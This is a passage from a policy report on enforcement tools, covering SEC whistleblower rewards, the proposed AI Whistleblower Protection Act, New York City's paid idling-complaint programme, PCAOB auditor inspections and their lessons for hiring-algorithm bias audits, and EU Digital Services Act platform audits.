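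Companies worry that rewards will lead employees to go straight to the government without giving the company a chance to fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found that when rewards rose, the share of whistleblowers who had first complained internally did not fall. They could study only complaints that ended in a lawsuit, though, so they would have missed any change among employees who never sued because their company fixed the problem. The SEC tries to encourage internal reporting by raising awards for people who use it. If an employee complains internally and then contacts the SEC within 120 days, the agency also treats the tip as if it had arrived on the date of the internal complaint. But in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so employees who report only internally take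 a bigger legal risk.

Evidence on whether whistleblowers speed up enforcement is mixed. Call and colleagues found that regulators start enforcement sooner when a whistleblower is involved. But in the earlier version of their paper, those cases took ten months longer from start to finish, according to JD Supra, possibly because insiders give investigators more to check. Whistleblowers may also delay reporting on purpose, since a fraud that grows can bring a larger penalty and award. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblowers had unreasonably delayed reporting.

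Awards are also very unequal. The two people who split $98 million in 2024 received 38% of that year's total. This follows from paying a percentage, and it makes some sense, because the largest frauds usually do the most harm. But people who know about smaller violations have much less reason to come forward.

Confidentiality makes the SEC's decisions hard to check. Chicago Booth cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the programme "often ignores its own rules" and had enriched law firms that hired former SEC officials. An agency could publish its reasons for granting or denying awards without naming the people involved, but if only a few employees knew about a violation, even a short summary might reveal who reported it.

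### What an award would be worth under New York's law

The SEC's percentages produce large awards because securities penalties are large. The next table applies the same percentages to the penalties under New York's hiring audit law and, for contrast, to Meta's settlement with Texas under the state's biometric law. Neither law pays such awards.

| Case | Penalty | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
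| New York: $1,500 a day for a year | $547,500 | $54,750 | $164,250 |
| New York: $500 a day for a year | $182,500 | $18,250 | $54,750 |
| New York: $1,500 a day for 30 days | $45,000 | $4,500 | $13,500 |
| Texas: settlement with Meta | $1.4 billion | $140 million | $420 million |

Under the SEC's full rules, whistleblowers would receive nothing in any of the three New York cases, because the sanctions are below $1 million. At $1,500 a day in sanctions, an employer would have to break the law for 667 days to pass that threshold.

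Even without the threshold, few insiders would find the money worth the risk. If reporting costs someone $6,500 a year for ten years, they lose $65,000. The largest possible New York award would cover this only if the chance of winning it were at least 40%, and an award of 10% would not cover it even if it were certain. An engineer who earns $200,000 and loses 8.6% of that each year would lose $172,000 over ten years, more than the largest award.

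Employees of software vendors may be an exception, because they know which employers use a product and may know how those employers set it up. If one person's information led to the maximum penalty against 50 customers, the penalties would total about $27.4 million, and the award would be between $2.7 million and $8.2 million. The law would have to let the informant combine the cases. DCWP would still need evidence from each employer, since a vendor's engineer may not know how much weight a recruiter gives to the score.

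A city could instead pay informants a fixed minimum, say $100,000, from a fund of penalties collected under several laws, so that the reward would not depend on the size of one employer's fine. But the city would sometimes pay more for a tip than it collected as a result, and a high minimum could tempt someone to cause a violation in order to report it. The SEC reduces awards for people who took part in the misconduct, and doing the same would lessen that temptation.

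Daily penalties also tempt informants to wait before reporting. At 30% of $1,500, an informant's award grows by $450 for every day the employer continues to break the law. New York could remove this temptation by counting only the days up to, say, a month after the informant first learned of the violation.

A reward programme does not help if the agency ignores the tip. The SEC pays only when it brings a successful case, and DCWP has not followed up all the leads it already had. The False Claims Act lets informants continue a suit alone if the Justice Department declines to join. Since 2004, California has similarly let workers sue on the state's behalf for penalties under its labour code and keep a share.

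### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal bill for AI insiders would protect them but not pay them. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a must-pass law. Congress had not passed either version by 20 August, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

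The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report certain problems to a regulator, to Congress or to a manager. A person who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and legal fees. Employers could not use contracts to take these rights away or make people go to arbitration first.

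People could report weak security that might let someone steal an advanced AI system, violations of federal law involving AI, and any failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last category matters because much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for a group that supports AI whistleblowers, criticises the condition that there must be a failure to respond properly, because a company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

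The bill would do little to help enforce the hiring audit law. Its list of violations covers only federal law, so a recruiter who reported a missing bias audit would usually have no protection under it. Gitau and colleagues want to add state AI laws, several of which have their own whistleblower clauses, but that change would still leave out the hiring audit law because it is a city law.

Employees of AI developers can stand to lose much more than a year's salary. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, though OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The largest award in the New York example would have replaced about 8% of that equity. The bill doesn't mention equity, and Gitau and colleagues warn that courts have not settled whether such remedies include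 shares that an employee has yet to earn.

They also propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliation. They don't propose a bounty, but fines on this scale could pay for one. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, and a bounty of 10% to 30% of that would be $5 million to $15 million.

Outside evaluators, who test AI models before release, would still be exposed to retaliation. An evaluator may discover that a developer has misreported test results, but usually works for a separate organisation. The bill would stop that organisation from firing the evaluator for reporting the problem, but would not clearly stop the developer from retaliating by refusing to let the organisation test its next model.

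## Rewards for the public: New York City's truck idling complaints

New York City also pays people who have no inside knowledge. Under its Citizens Air Complaint Program, anyone who films a truck or bus idling for too long can send the video to the city and collect a share of the fine. The program led to more than 90,000 summonses in the year to June 2025.

### From video to payment

City law bans most vehicles from idling for more than three minutes, or for more than one minute beside a school or park. The Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) sets out the rules for reports in its *Citizens Air Complaint Program*. The public can report trucks, and buses with at least 15 passenger seats, but not cars. Trucks may idle to power equipment such as a lift or a refrigeration unit. City and state vehicles are exempt from fines.

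The video must carry a time and date stamp and show at least three minutes and one second of idling. Viewers must be able to hear the engine or see its exhaust, and to read the licence plate and the company's name. A report then goes through four steps:

1. The person files the video online within 90 days, and at least two DEP reviewers check it.
2. If the evidence is good enough, DEP issues a summons to the vehicle's owner.
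3. The Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings (OATH), the city's tribunal, hears the case. The person who filmed the truck may have to testify.
4. If OATH upholds the summons and the company pays, the person emails OATH to ask for the reward.

The reward is 25% of the fine collected. If DEP declines to issue a summons, the person can take the case to OATH alone and keep 50%, as then DEP commissioner Rohit Aggarwala told the City Council (citymeetings.nyc, *Overview of the Citizens Air Complaint Program (CACP)*, 2024). Fines run from $350 to $2,000, so the smallest reward is $87.50 when DEP pursues the case.

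Fines rise for repeat offences, but DEP treats a case as a repeat offence only if the complainant looks up the company's earlier summonses and supplies their numbers. Complainants have a reason to do this because a larger fine brings a larger reward.

### Growth in complaints and fines

The figures up to 2019 come from NYC DEP slides, the 2023 figure from a statement on the New York State Senate website, and the 2022 and 2024 figures from WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*.

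| Year | Complaints from the public |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 56 |
| 2017 | 26 |
| 2018 | 1,272 |
| 2019 | 5,611 |
| 2022 | about 49,000 |
| 2023 | more than 86,000 |
| 2024 | about 124,000 |

The city received another 62,680 complaints between January and 21 May 2026, according to the City of New York's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026). At that pace, the year would set a record.

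Most complaints lead to a penalty. NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023* lists 72,053 idling summonses and about $38 million in penalties, or roughly $530 per summons. Some of those summonses came from ordinary calls to 311. DEP won 95% of the cases it took to OATH, the city's administrative court, that year, partly because it rejects weak videos first. One participant wrote in Streetsblog NYC's *A Lethal Threat to New York City's Air and Citizen Enforcement* (2024) that DEP had rejected 10 of his first 11 complaints.

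The city has collected much less in fines than it has imposed. Jalopnik's *NYC Pays Citizens To Report Emissions Infractions* puts the revenue from 2018 to 2023 at about $50 million.

A small group files most of the complaints. More than 900 people took part in 2023, filing an average of about 95 complaints each, but some filed far more. The two top earners that WDEF named had made $895,737 and $748,825. At $87.50 per successful complaint, earning the larger sum would take more than 10,000 of them, or fewer with higher fines and 50% shares.

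### Delays and unpaid fines

A case usually takes at least 15 months from complaint to decision. Companies can delay the decision further, according to *Bus Companies and Other Commercial Vehicles Delay OATH Hearings for Idling Violations* (2026), an analysis by Reinvent Albany, a watchdog group that supports the programme. Of 13,837 hearings scheduled for one month in summer 2026, 19% had already been rescheduled at least once, most often because the company had not turned up. A company that misses a hearing has up to a year to ask for a new one, or longer in exceptional circumstances.

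Some companies pay few of their fines. OATH had found Go New York Tours, a sightseeing bus company, in violation 1,827 times, and the company had paid 351 of those fines, or 19%. At that rate, a $350 fine has an expected cost of about $67. Corporate Express, which runs shuttle buses, had paid two of its 84 fines. OATH said that its rules treat every respondent equally and don't allow indefinite delay (Meyer 2026, *Watchdog*).

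The city can collect unpaid fines when it tries. In early 2026, its finance department pursued Amazon and its delivery contractors, which had the largest unpaid total, and recovered just over $9 million.

The slow process also makes fines a weaker warning. A trucking association told the council in 2024 that companies learned of a violation nine months later on average (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Zach Miller, Director of Metro Region Operations* (2024)). By then a driver who idles on every delivery could have repeated the offence hundreds of times, and the company would struggle to reconstruct what happened on the first day. DEP has since let accused companies watch the videos online, which helps them see the evidence but doesn't notify them any sooner.

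### Whether trucks idle less

DEP's annual report counts complaints, summonses and penalties, but it doesn't measure idling. Neither do the other figures that supporters and critics of the programme cite. Complaint totals can't be used to estimate it, because they rise when more people film trucks, even if fewer trucks idle.

Anecdotal evidence on whether complaints reduce idling is mixed. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Jonathan Robadu, Member of UCATS 3882* (2024), a participant says that one paper company's trucks always idled outside his office until he reported them, and that complaints about the company had since fallen across the city. Total complaints were rising at the time, so a general loss of interest in filming can't explain the fall. Loomis, an armoured car company, agreed to electrify its whole fleet after 420 complaints, according to City of New York's *Mayor Adams Calls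 Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023). But Go New York Tours had received 4,268 violations by June 2026, so the fines had evidently not stopped it from idling.

Any effect is probably uneven across the city. Maps that Aggarwala showed the council had most complaints coming from central Manhattan, the wealthier parts of Brooklyn and western Queens, and few from the neighbourhoods that most needed cleaner air (citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024)). He inferred that the programme mainly deters idling in Manhattan. That is plausible, but trucks cross the city, and a company that retrains its drivers after a Manhattan fine may idle less in the Bronx too. Counting idling trucks on randomly chosen blocks each year could settle the question fairly cheaply.

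The programme may have reduced enforcement elsewhere. By March 2025 it took up 94% of administrative staff time and 65% of inspectors' time in DEP's air and noise division, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025). The fines go into the city's general fund, so each complaint adds to DEP's work without giving it money to hire reviewers.

### Harassment, fraud and profit

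DEP objects mainly to participants' abuse of its staff. According to NYC DEP's *DEP Testimony* (2024), participants emailed a staff member a suicide hotline number and accused the department of turning the city into "a deadly gas chamber". A proposed code of conduct would let DEP ban people for this kind of behaviour. Participants reply that a vague duty to be "decorous" would let DEP silence its critics. They point out in Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024) that OATH dismissed most of the cases DEP brought against them for false or misleading complaints, some of which concerned clerical errors. A narrower code would meet both concerns. Aggarwala himself suggested disciplining participants only for conduct that would get an inspector disciplined, such as falsifying evidence or threatening people.

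Participants also face harassment. Drivers have occasionally assaulted people who filmed them, according to Jalopnik's *Bounty Hunters Seek Out Idling Trucks In NYC*.

Fraud appears to be rare. In 2023, DEP issued fraud summonses to four of the roughly 900 participants (citymeetings.nyc's *Unprofessional behavior and fraud in the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024)). In one type of case, a person submitted videos supposedly taken at the same time in different boroughs. DEP may have missed subtler cases, but framing an innocent company is much harder with a continuous, time-stamped video than with a written accusation.

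The objection to profit is partly about fairness. Some participants talk of making $150,000 to $250,000 a year, while DEP's inspectors earn $50,000 to $60,000. Michael Streeter, a participant who says he earns more than $100,000 from complaints, answered "so what?" at the council hearing and blamed the complicated filing process for leaving the work to a skilled few (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Michael Streeter, Member of the Public* (2024)). His reply is reasonable on cost, since the city pays only when a violator does and usually keeps 75% of the fine.

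Aggarwala's other argument, reported in citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of proposed legislation and recommendations* (2024), is harder to answer. He says the rewards have created a lobby that gains from summonses and not from cleaner air. Participants have opposed a plan to halve fines for trucks fitted with devices that shut off the engine, arguing that drivers can disable them. They may be right, but they would also lose income if the devices worked. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount their policy advice, but it matters much less for their evidence, because anyone can check a video.

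DEP proposed replacing the percentage-based reward with a flat $100, or $150 for people who pursue a case themselves. When DEP pursues the case, $100 is slightly more than the present reward for a $350 fine, but only a fifth of the present $500 reward for a $2,000 fine. People would therefore have much less reason to research a company's record.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025, the city has required anyone who reports idling beside a school or park to show the school or park in the video. Larger changes have stalled. The 2024 bill would have halved the rewards and cut the filing deadline from 90 days to five. Its sponsor introduced a new version in February 2026, with adjusted rewards, a code of conduct and ways for companies to correct violations. A council committee has put off a decision on it, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 561* (2026).

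Companies have also sought exemptions and filed lawsuits. In December 2025 DEP gave its largest exemption ever to Academy, a charter bus company with more than $500,000 in idling violations (Streetsblog NYC, *Cough, Cough*, 2025). In May 2026 Greyhound and other bus companies sued the city in federal court. They object that the city dismisses summonses against public vehicles that are subject to the same idling rules (complaint posted by the American Bus Association, 2026). The state's trucking association has also sued (Guthrie, *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*, 2026).

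### Payment and visibility

From July 2023 to June 2025, DEP issued 164,785 summonses on the public's idling complaints, according to the *Department of Environmental Protection* chapter of the New York City mayor's yearly management report. In the same two years, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) received two complaints about hiring software. Unlike with hiring software, the city pays people for idling complaints, and they can see the violation from the street.

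| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the public | Idling trucks in 2017: 26 complaints | Idling trucks in 2024: about 124,000 complaints |
| Hidden from the public | Hiring software, July 2023 to June 2025: 2 complaints | No such programme in New York |

Trucks were just as easy to see in 2017, so visibility was not enough by itself. The reward can't be credited with all of the growth either, because the 2018 law that introduced the 25% share also required DEP to publicise the programme and explain the rules, and DEP replaced notarised paper forms with an online system.

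Complaints about other kinds of air pollution give a rough comparison, since the public can often see or smell the problem but mostly gets no reward for reporting it. These complaints fell by 10% between fiscal 2024 and 2025, while summonses from the idling programme rose by 21%. Some people may have switched from one kind of complaint to the other, but that would also suggest that rewards affect what people report.

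Rewards would probably increase complaints about hiring software too. In the invented example from earlier, 5,000 applicants learned about the software, but only 12 or 13 tried to complain. If a reward raised both the share who knew the law and the share of those people who tried to complain from 5% to 50%, 1,250 people would try. Most of them would have little evidence to send, though, because a rejected applicant can't show how much weight a recruiter gave to a score, whereas a three-minute video proves nearly all of an idling case. The reward would also do nothing about employers that hide their software completely.

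### AI duties that an outsider could check

Some duties under AI laws do leave evidence on public pages. The table covers New York's hiring law, except for the row on Illinois.

| Possible violation | What an outsider can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Expired audit | The audit's date | Whether the employer still uses the tool |
| Incomplete audit summary | Which required figures are missing | Nothing that affects this duty |
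| Miscalculated impact ratios | Errors in the arithmetic, if the selection rates are there | Whether the rates are true |
| No audit summary | That none is online | Whether the law covers the employer |
| No notice to candidates | That none is online | Whether the employer emailed it, or needed to send one |
| No retention policy for biometric data (Illinois) | That none is online | Whether the company scans anyone |
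| Auditor with a stake in the vendor | Ties that the companies have announced | Private payments and investments |
| Audit based on invented scores | Suspicious patterns, such as identical rates for every group | The real applicant records |

Outsiders also can't tell whether an AI developer had consent to use its training data, or whether it ran the safety tests it describes.

A reward for reporting missing audits would work badly under the current law. The Cornell students spent up to half an hour on each employer, and a reward of 25% of a $500 penalty is $125. If DCWP could prove a violation in one in ten cases, people would earn an average of $12.50 per search, and DCWP would have to investigate ten employers to collect one fine.

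Expired audits are a better target for complaints, especially if the employer's careers page still says it uses the tool. An expired audit and a notice still posted together come close to proving a violation, and dated screenshots of both could serve as evidence, as video does in idling complaints. But the employer may have stopped using the tool and forgotten to take down the notice, so DCWP would still need to ask whether it is in use.

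But the city doesn't need to pay the public to find violations on careers pages. Idling trucks are spread over thousands of streets, and inspectors couldn't watch them all, but one person at a desk could check every careers page, or a program could do it every night.

The city's records office already does something similar for government reports. Its library staff keep a list of which reports each agency owes and when, ask for any that are missing, and post the request publicly where the report should be. In January 2026 the NYC Department of Records and Information Services (2026) asked DEP for its yearly report on idling complaints, which was a year overdue. The staff could do this because they knew which agency owed the report and when, but DCWP has no such list of employers.

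## Inspecting the auditors: US oversight of accounting firms

Outsiders can see when a published audit has expired, but they usually can't tell whether the auditor did the work properly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks this for company accounts by inspecting the auditors.

### Why Congress created the board

Before 2002, the US auditing profession had regulated itself for more than 50 years, according to *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*. Self-regulation lost its credibility after frauds at two companies that Arthur Andersen audited. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships. In 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom admitted recording billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments, which inflated its profits. Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for its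 audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, so Andersen would have risked losing about $52 million a year by objecting to Enron's accounts.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to companies they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors, rather than management, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish misconduct, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* summarises.

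### How an inspection works

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit companies listed in the US. It must then file a yearly report naming these clients, so the PCAOB knows which audits exist. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller ones at least once every three years.

Inspectors read parts of the auditor's files. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors chose 48 for their risk, 12 at random and four to examine particular topics. Three of the 64 audits were seriously deficient. In one, Deloitte did not test any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a consumer goods company used to record some of its revenue.

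Inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's managers or books, so they often can't tell whether the accounts themselves are wrong. In Gujarat, by contrast, the back-checkers measured the pollution again.

Accounting firms have an incentive to find out which audits inspectors will choose. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) $50 million, partly because its staff had obtained leaked lists of planned inspections and altered past audit work.

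After an inspection, the firm has 30 days to respond to a draft report, and the PCAOB can then change the findings. The firm has another 30 days to ask the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, to review the final version. The published report identifies companies only by labels such as "Issuer A", so investors can't tell whether the audit of a company they invested in was deficient.

Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret for 12 months, and the PCAOB publishes them only if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In September, the PCAOB (2026) released additional parts of two reports for this reason. If a firm or an individual auditor breaks the rules, the PCAOB can also fine them, bar the individual or revoke the firm's registration.

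The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies, brokers and dealers. The levy is $306 million for 2026, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Because the levy is mandatory, a company can't withhold money from a strict inspector the way it can replace a strict auditor.

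### What the deficiency rates mean

The most widely used figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In 2025 the PCAOB inspected 143 firms and examined parts of 780 audits. The figures in the table come from Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

| Firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
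|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 20% | 8% |
| Six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms, inspected yearly | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors mostly choose audits they expect to be difficult, so these rates don't represent all audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 200 are risky. If 20% of the risky audits and 5% of the rest are deficient, the firm has 80 deficient audits, or 8% of the total. If inspectors choose 48 risky audits and 12 of the others, they will find about ten deficient ones, a rate of 17%.

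Deloitte's results from 2023 to 2025 show a similar difference. Inspectors found problems in 21 of the 138 audits they chose based on risk (15%) and in three of the 45 they chose in other ways (7%). These numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Random selections from one firm in one year are also too few to give a reliable deficiency rate. None of Deloitte's 12 randomly selected audits in 2025 was deficient, but that result is consistent with a true rate as high as 22%. The PCAOB could get a much better estimate by pooling randomly selected audits from all the large firms over several years. Even that estimate might be too low, since inspectors review only part of each audit.

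The Big Four's improvement in 2025 was too large to be chance, but its cause is disputed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the board or the SEC removed findings from the draft reports. If earlier trends had continued, the deficiency rate would have been 14% to 17%. The four reports were also finished up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before all four had the same date. This is speculation, as the post says, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret.

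EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the fall in its deficiency rate from 28% to 5% (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Smaller US firms also improved a lot, which suggests that audits got better or inspections became more lenient for all firms, rather than that the Big Four received special treatment. The Big Four's rate had also been as low as 12% in 2020 (Thomson Reuters, *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*). But without the draft reports, outsiders can't rule out interference.

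### Whether inspections improve audits

Deficiency rates can't show what inspections achieve, because no rates exist from before inspections began. Some foreign governments did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, even those with clients listed in the US. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect.

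The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspection regime. Once it began, auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business, and they reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Auditors who expect an inspection might issue more warnings just to protect themselves, but that wouldn't easily explain the difference in profit manipulation. The results held in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

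Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied investors instead. They measured how strongly share prices react when a company's profits differ from expectations, which in simplified form is

price reaction = a + b × earnings surprise

If investors trust the accounts more, b should rise. For example, if it rises from 3 to 4, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moves the price by 4% instead of 3%. Companies came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could compare companies already under the regime with companies that were not. They found that reactions to earnings surprises became significantly stronger under the regime, and trading volume around annual reports also rose. Investors apparently found the accounts more credible, although this doesn't directly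 measure whether the audits were better.

Inspections also seem to improve audits that inspectors never see. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the US and so were outside the PCAOB's remit. Audits of these companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors.

### Objections to the system

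Since inspectors can judge only what is in the files, auditors may put more effort into paperwork than into finding errors. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit industry's view, notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six largest firms in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This suggests most deficiencies don't hide large errors, though inspectors who can't see a company's books will miss some. Even when the accounts turn out to be right, an auditor who skipped a test has put investors at risk.

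The system is also expensive. The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about $400 million, or roughly $510,000 for each audit it examined, although the money also paid for standards and enforcement. King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that SEC chairman Paul Atkins has likened the levy that funds the PCAOB to a tax on public companies. Preventing one fraud the size of WorldCom's could save enough to pay for many years of inspections, but nobody can show how many such frauds the PCAOB has prevented.

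Inspection reports can be slow to appear. The latest ones on the six largest firms came out on 13 August 2026 and mostly cover accounts for 2024. The PCAOB can publish sooner, as it did with the previous year's reports, which came out in March 2025. Firms learn about the problems well before the public does, so they can start fixing them earlier.

The hardest objection to answer is that the client still pays the auditor. DeFond and Lennox point out that fixing deficiencies can raise audit fees and lead to more critical opinions, both of which make clients more likely to dismiss the auditor. But in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2015), they found that inspections improved audits of companies' financial controls. Inspections therefore seem to help even when the client pays, but they leave in place the conflict of interest that Gujarat's random assignment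 and central payment of auditors were meant to remove.

### Political control in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. Canadian Accountant reports that the board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July, apparently at Atkins's request. By August 2026 only one of the previous five members remained. The SEC appoints the members and, since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), can dismiss them at will.

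Enforcement fell sharply after Williams left. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity 2025 Year in Review* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the departure and five afterwards. Penalties for the year fell by half to $17.6 million, still above the average for the previous five years, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. Staff may have hurried to finish cases before the leadership changed, which would explain some of the drop.

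The SEC also approves the PCAOB's budget. It cut the 2026 budget by 9.4% and halved the chair's pay. The PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget* projected that staff would fall from 864 to 817 over the year. The board has since approved a smaller budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh (2026) in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

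The new leadership has moved to loosen some controls. In 2026 it proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

But the PCAOB has also created five specialist enforcement units, according to Prickett (2026), in *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*. Its five-year plan directs investigations towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This could make the best use of a smaller staff, but an auditor who skips audit tests without causing a visible loss would be less likely to be investigated.

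A levy protects an inspectorate from the firms it inspects, but it offers little protection from politicians who control the budget and appointments.

### What exists for algorithm auditors

New York's bias auditors operate under almost none of these controls.

| | Auditors of listed companies | Bias auditors under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required | None |
| Standards | Detailed rules for planning, testing and documenting an audit | A formula for the impact ratio and a test of independence |
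| Inspection | Every year or every three years | None |
| Sanctions on auditors | Fines, bans and loss of registration | None, since the penalties fall on employers |

Some of the missing parts exist elsewhere. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, but it is voluntary and covers how a company manages AI, not whether a particular tool is biased. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because national authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that check certain high-risk systems, and can withdraw that approval. However, the Act lets developers of hiring software check their own systems.

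*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) recommended an audit oversight board for algorithms that would accredit auditors. California's AB 1405, a more limited bill introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law. The public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors, but the bill did not provide for inspections. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) favoured starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification or registration.

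The yearly list of clients may be the most useful feature for New York to copy. Some employers have paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. If auditors had to report every audit to DCWP, the department could compare those reports with employers' websites and find the unpublished audits. Employers that expected a bad result might then decide not to commission an audit.

Bias audits would also be easier to inspect than financial audits. Researchers found only 116 published bias audits from the law's first 16 months. A small team could recalculate the results of all of them from the original records, which would avoid unrepresentative samples. Broader audits, which lack agreed standards, would be harder to inspect.

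Paying for the inspectors would be harder. A $1 million programme funded by a fee on 100 audits a year would add $10,000 to the cost of each. In the earlier illustration, that would raise an employer's cost from $20,000 to $30,000, and the detection probability needed to make it comply from 3.7% to 5.5%. Only employers that obey the law would pay the fee. Funding the programme from general taxation or penalties would avoid this, though DCWP has collected few penalties, if any, under the law.

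## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union makes the largest online platforms pay for an outside audit every year and, unlike New York, keeps a list of the companies that must have one. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) sets duties on illegal content, advertising and recommender systems (the algorithms that choose what each user sees). Auditors have given almost every platform a negative verdict on at least one duty. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, imposed the first fine under the Act on X (formerly Twitter) in December 2025, but the audits contributed little to that decision.

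### How the system works

The Commission designates a platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its extra duties begin four months later. Every year it must then:

1. assess the risks that its service creates for society, such as harm to minors or elections, and take steps to reduce them;
2. hire and pay an independent auditor to check whether it meets its duties under the Act;
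3. respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month, by carrying them out or explaining why it won't;
4. send the risk assessment, the audit and its response to the Commission, and publish them without confidential details.

The auditor judges each duty separately as positive, positive with comments, or negative. Google explains in its response to its second audit that the auditor recommends changes unless the verdict is a plain positive. The auditor can't take a fee that depends on the result, and must step down after ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat. The Commission's audit rules, reproduced by Lexaris, also bar platforms from interfering with the audit and allow no gap between the periods that successive audits cover.

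The platforms also pay for the Commission's supervision, through a yearly fee based on their number of users. The Act caps the fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees charged to Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court let the fees stand for up to a year while the Commission corrected the error.

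The Commission can demand documents, interview people and inspect offices. It can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for each violation.

### What the auditors concluded

In 2024, all 19 audited services except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. The 2025 round covered 23 services, two of which had not published their audit reports by early December. Of the other 21 services, 19 received a negative opinion, one a positive opinion, and one a positive opinion with comments.

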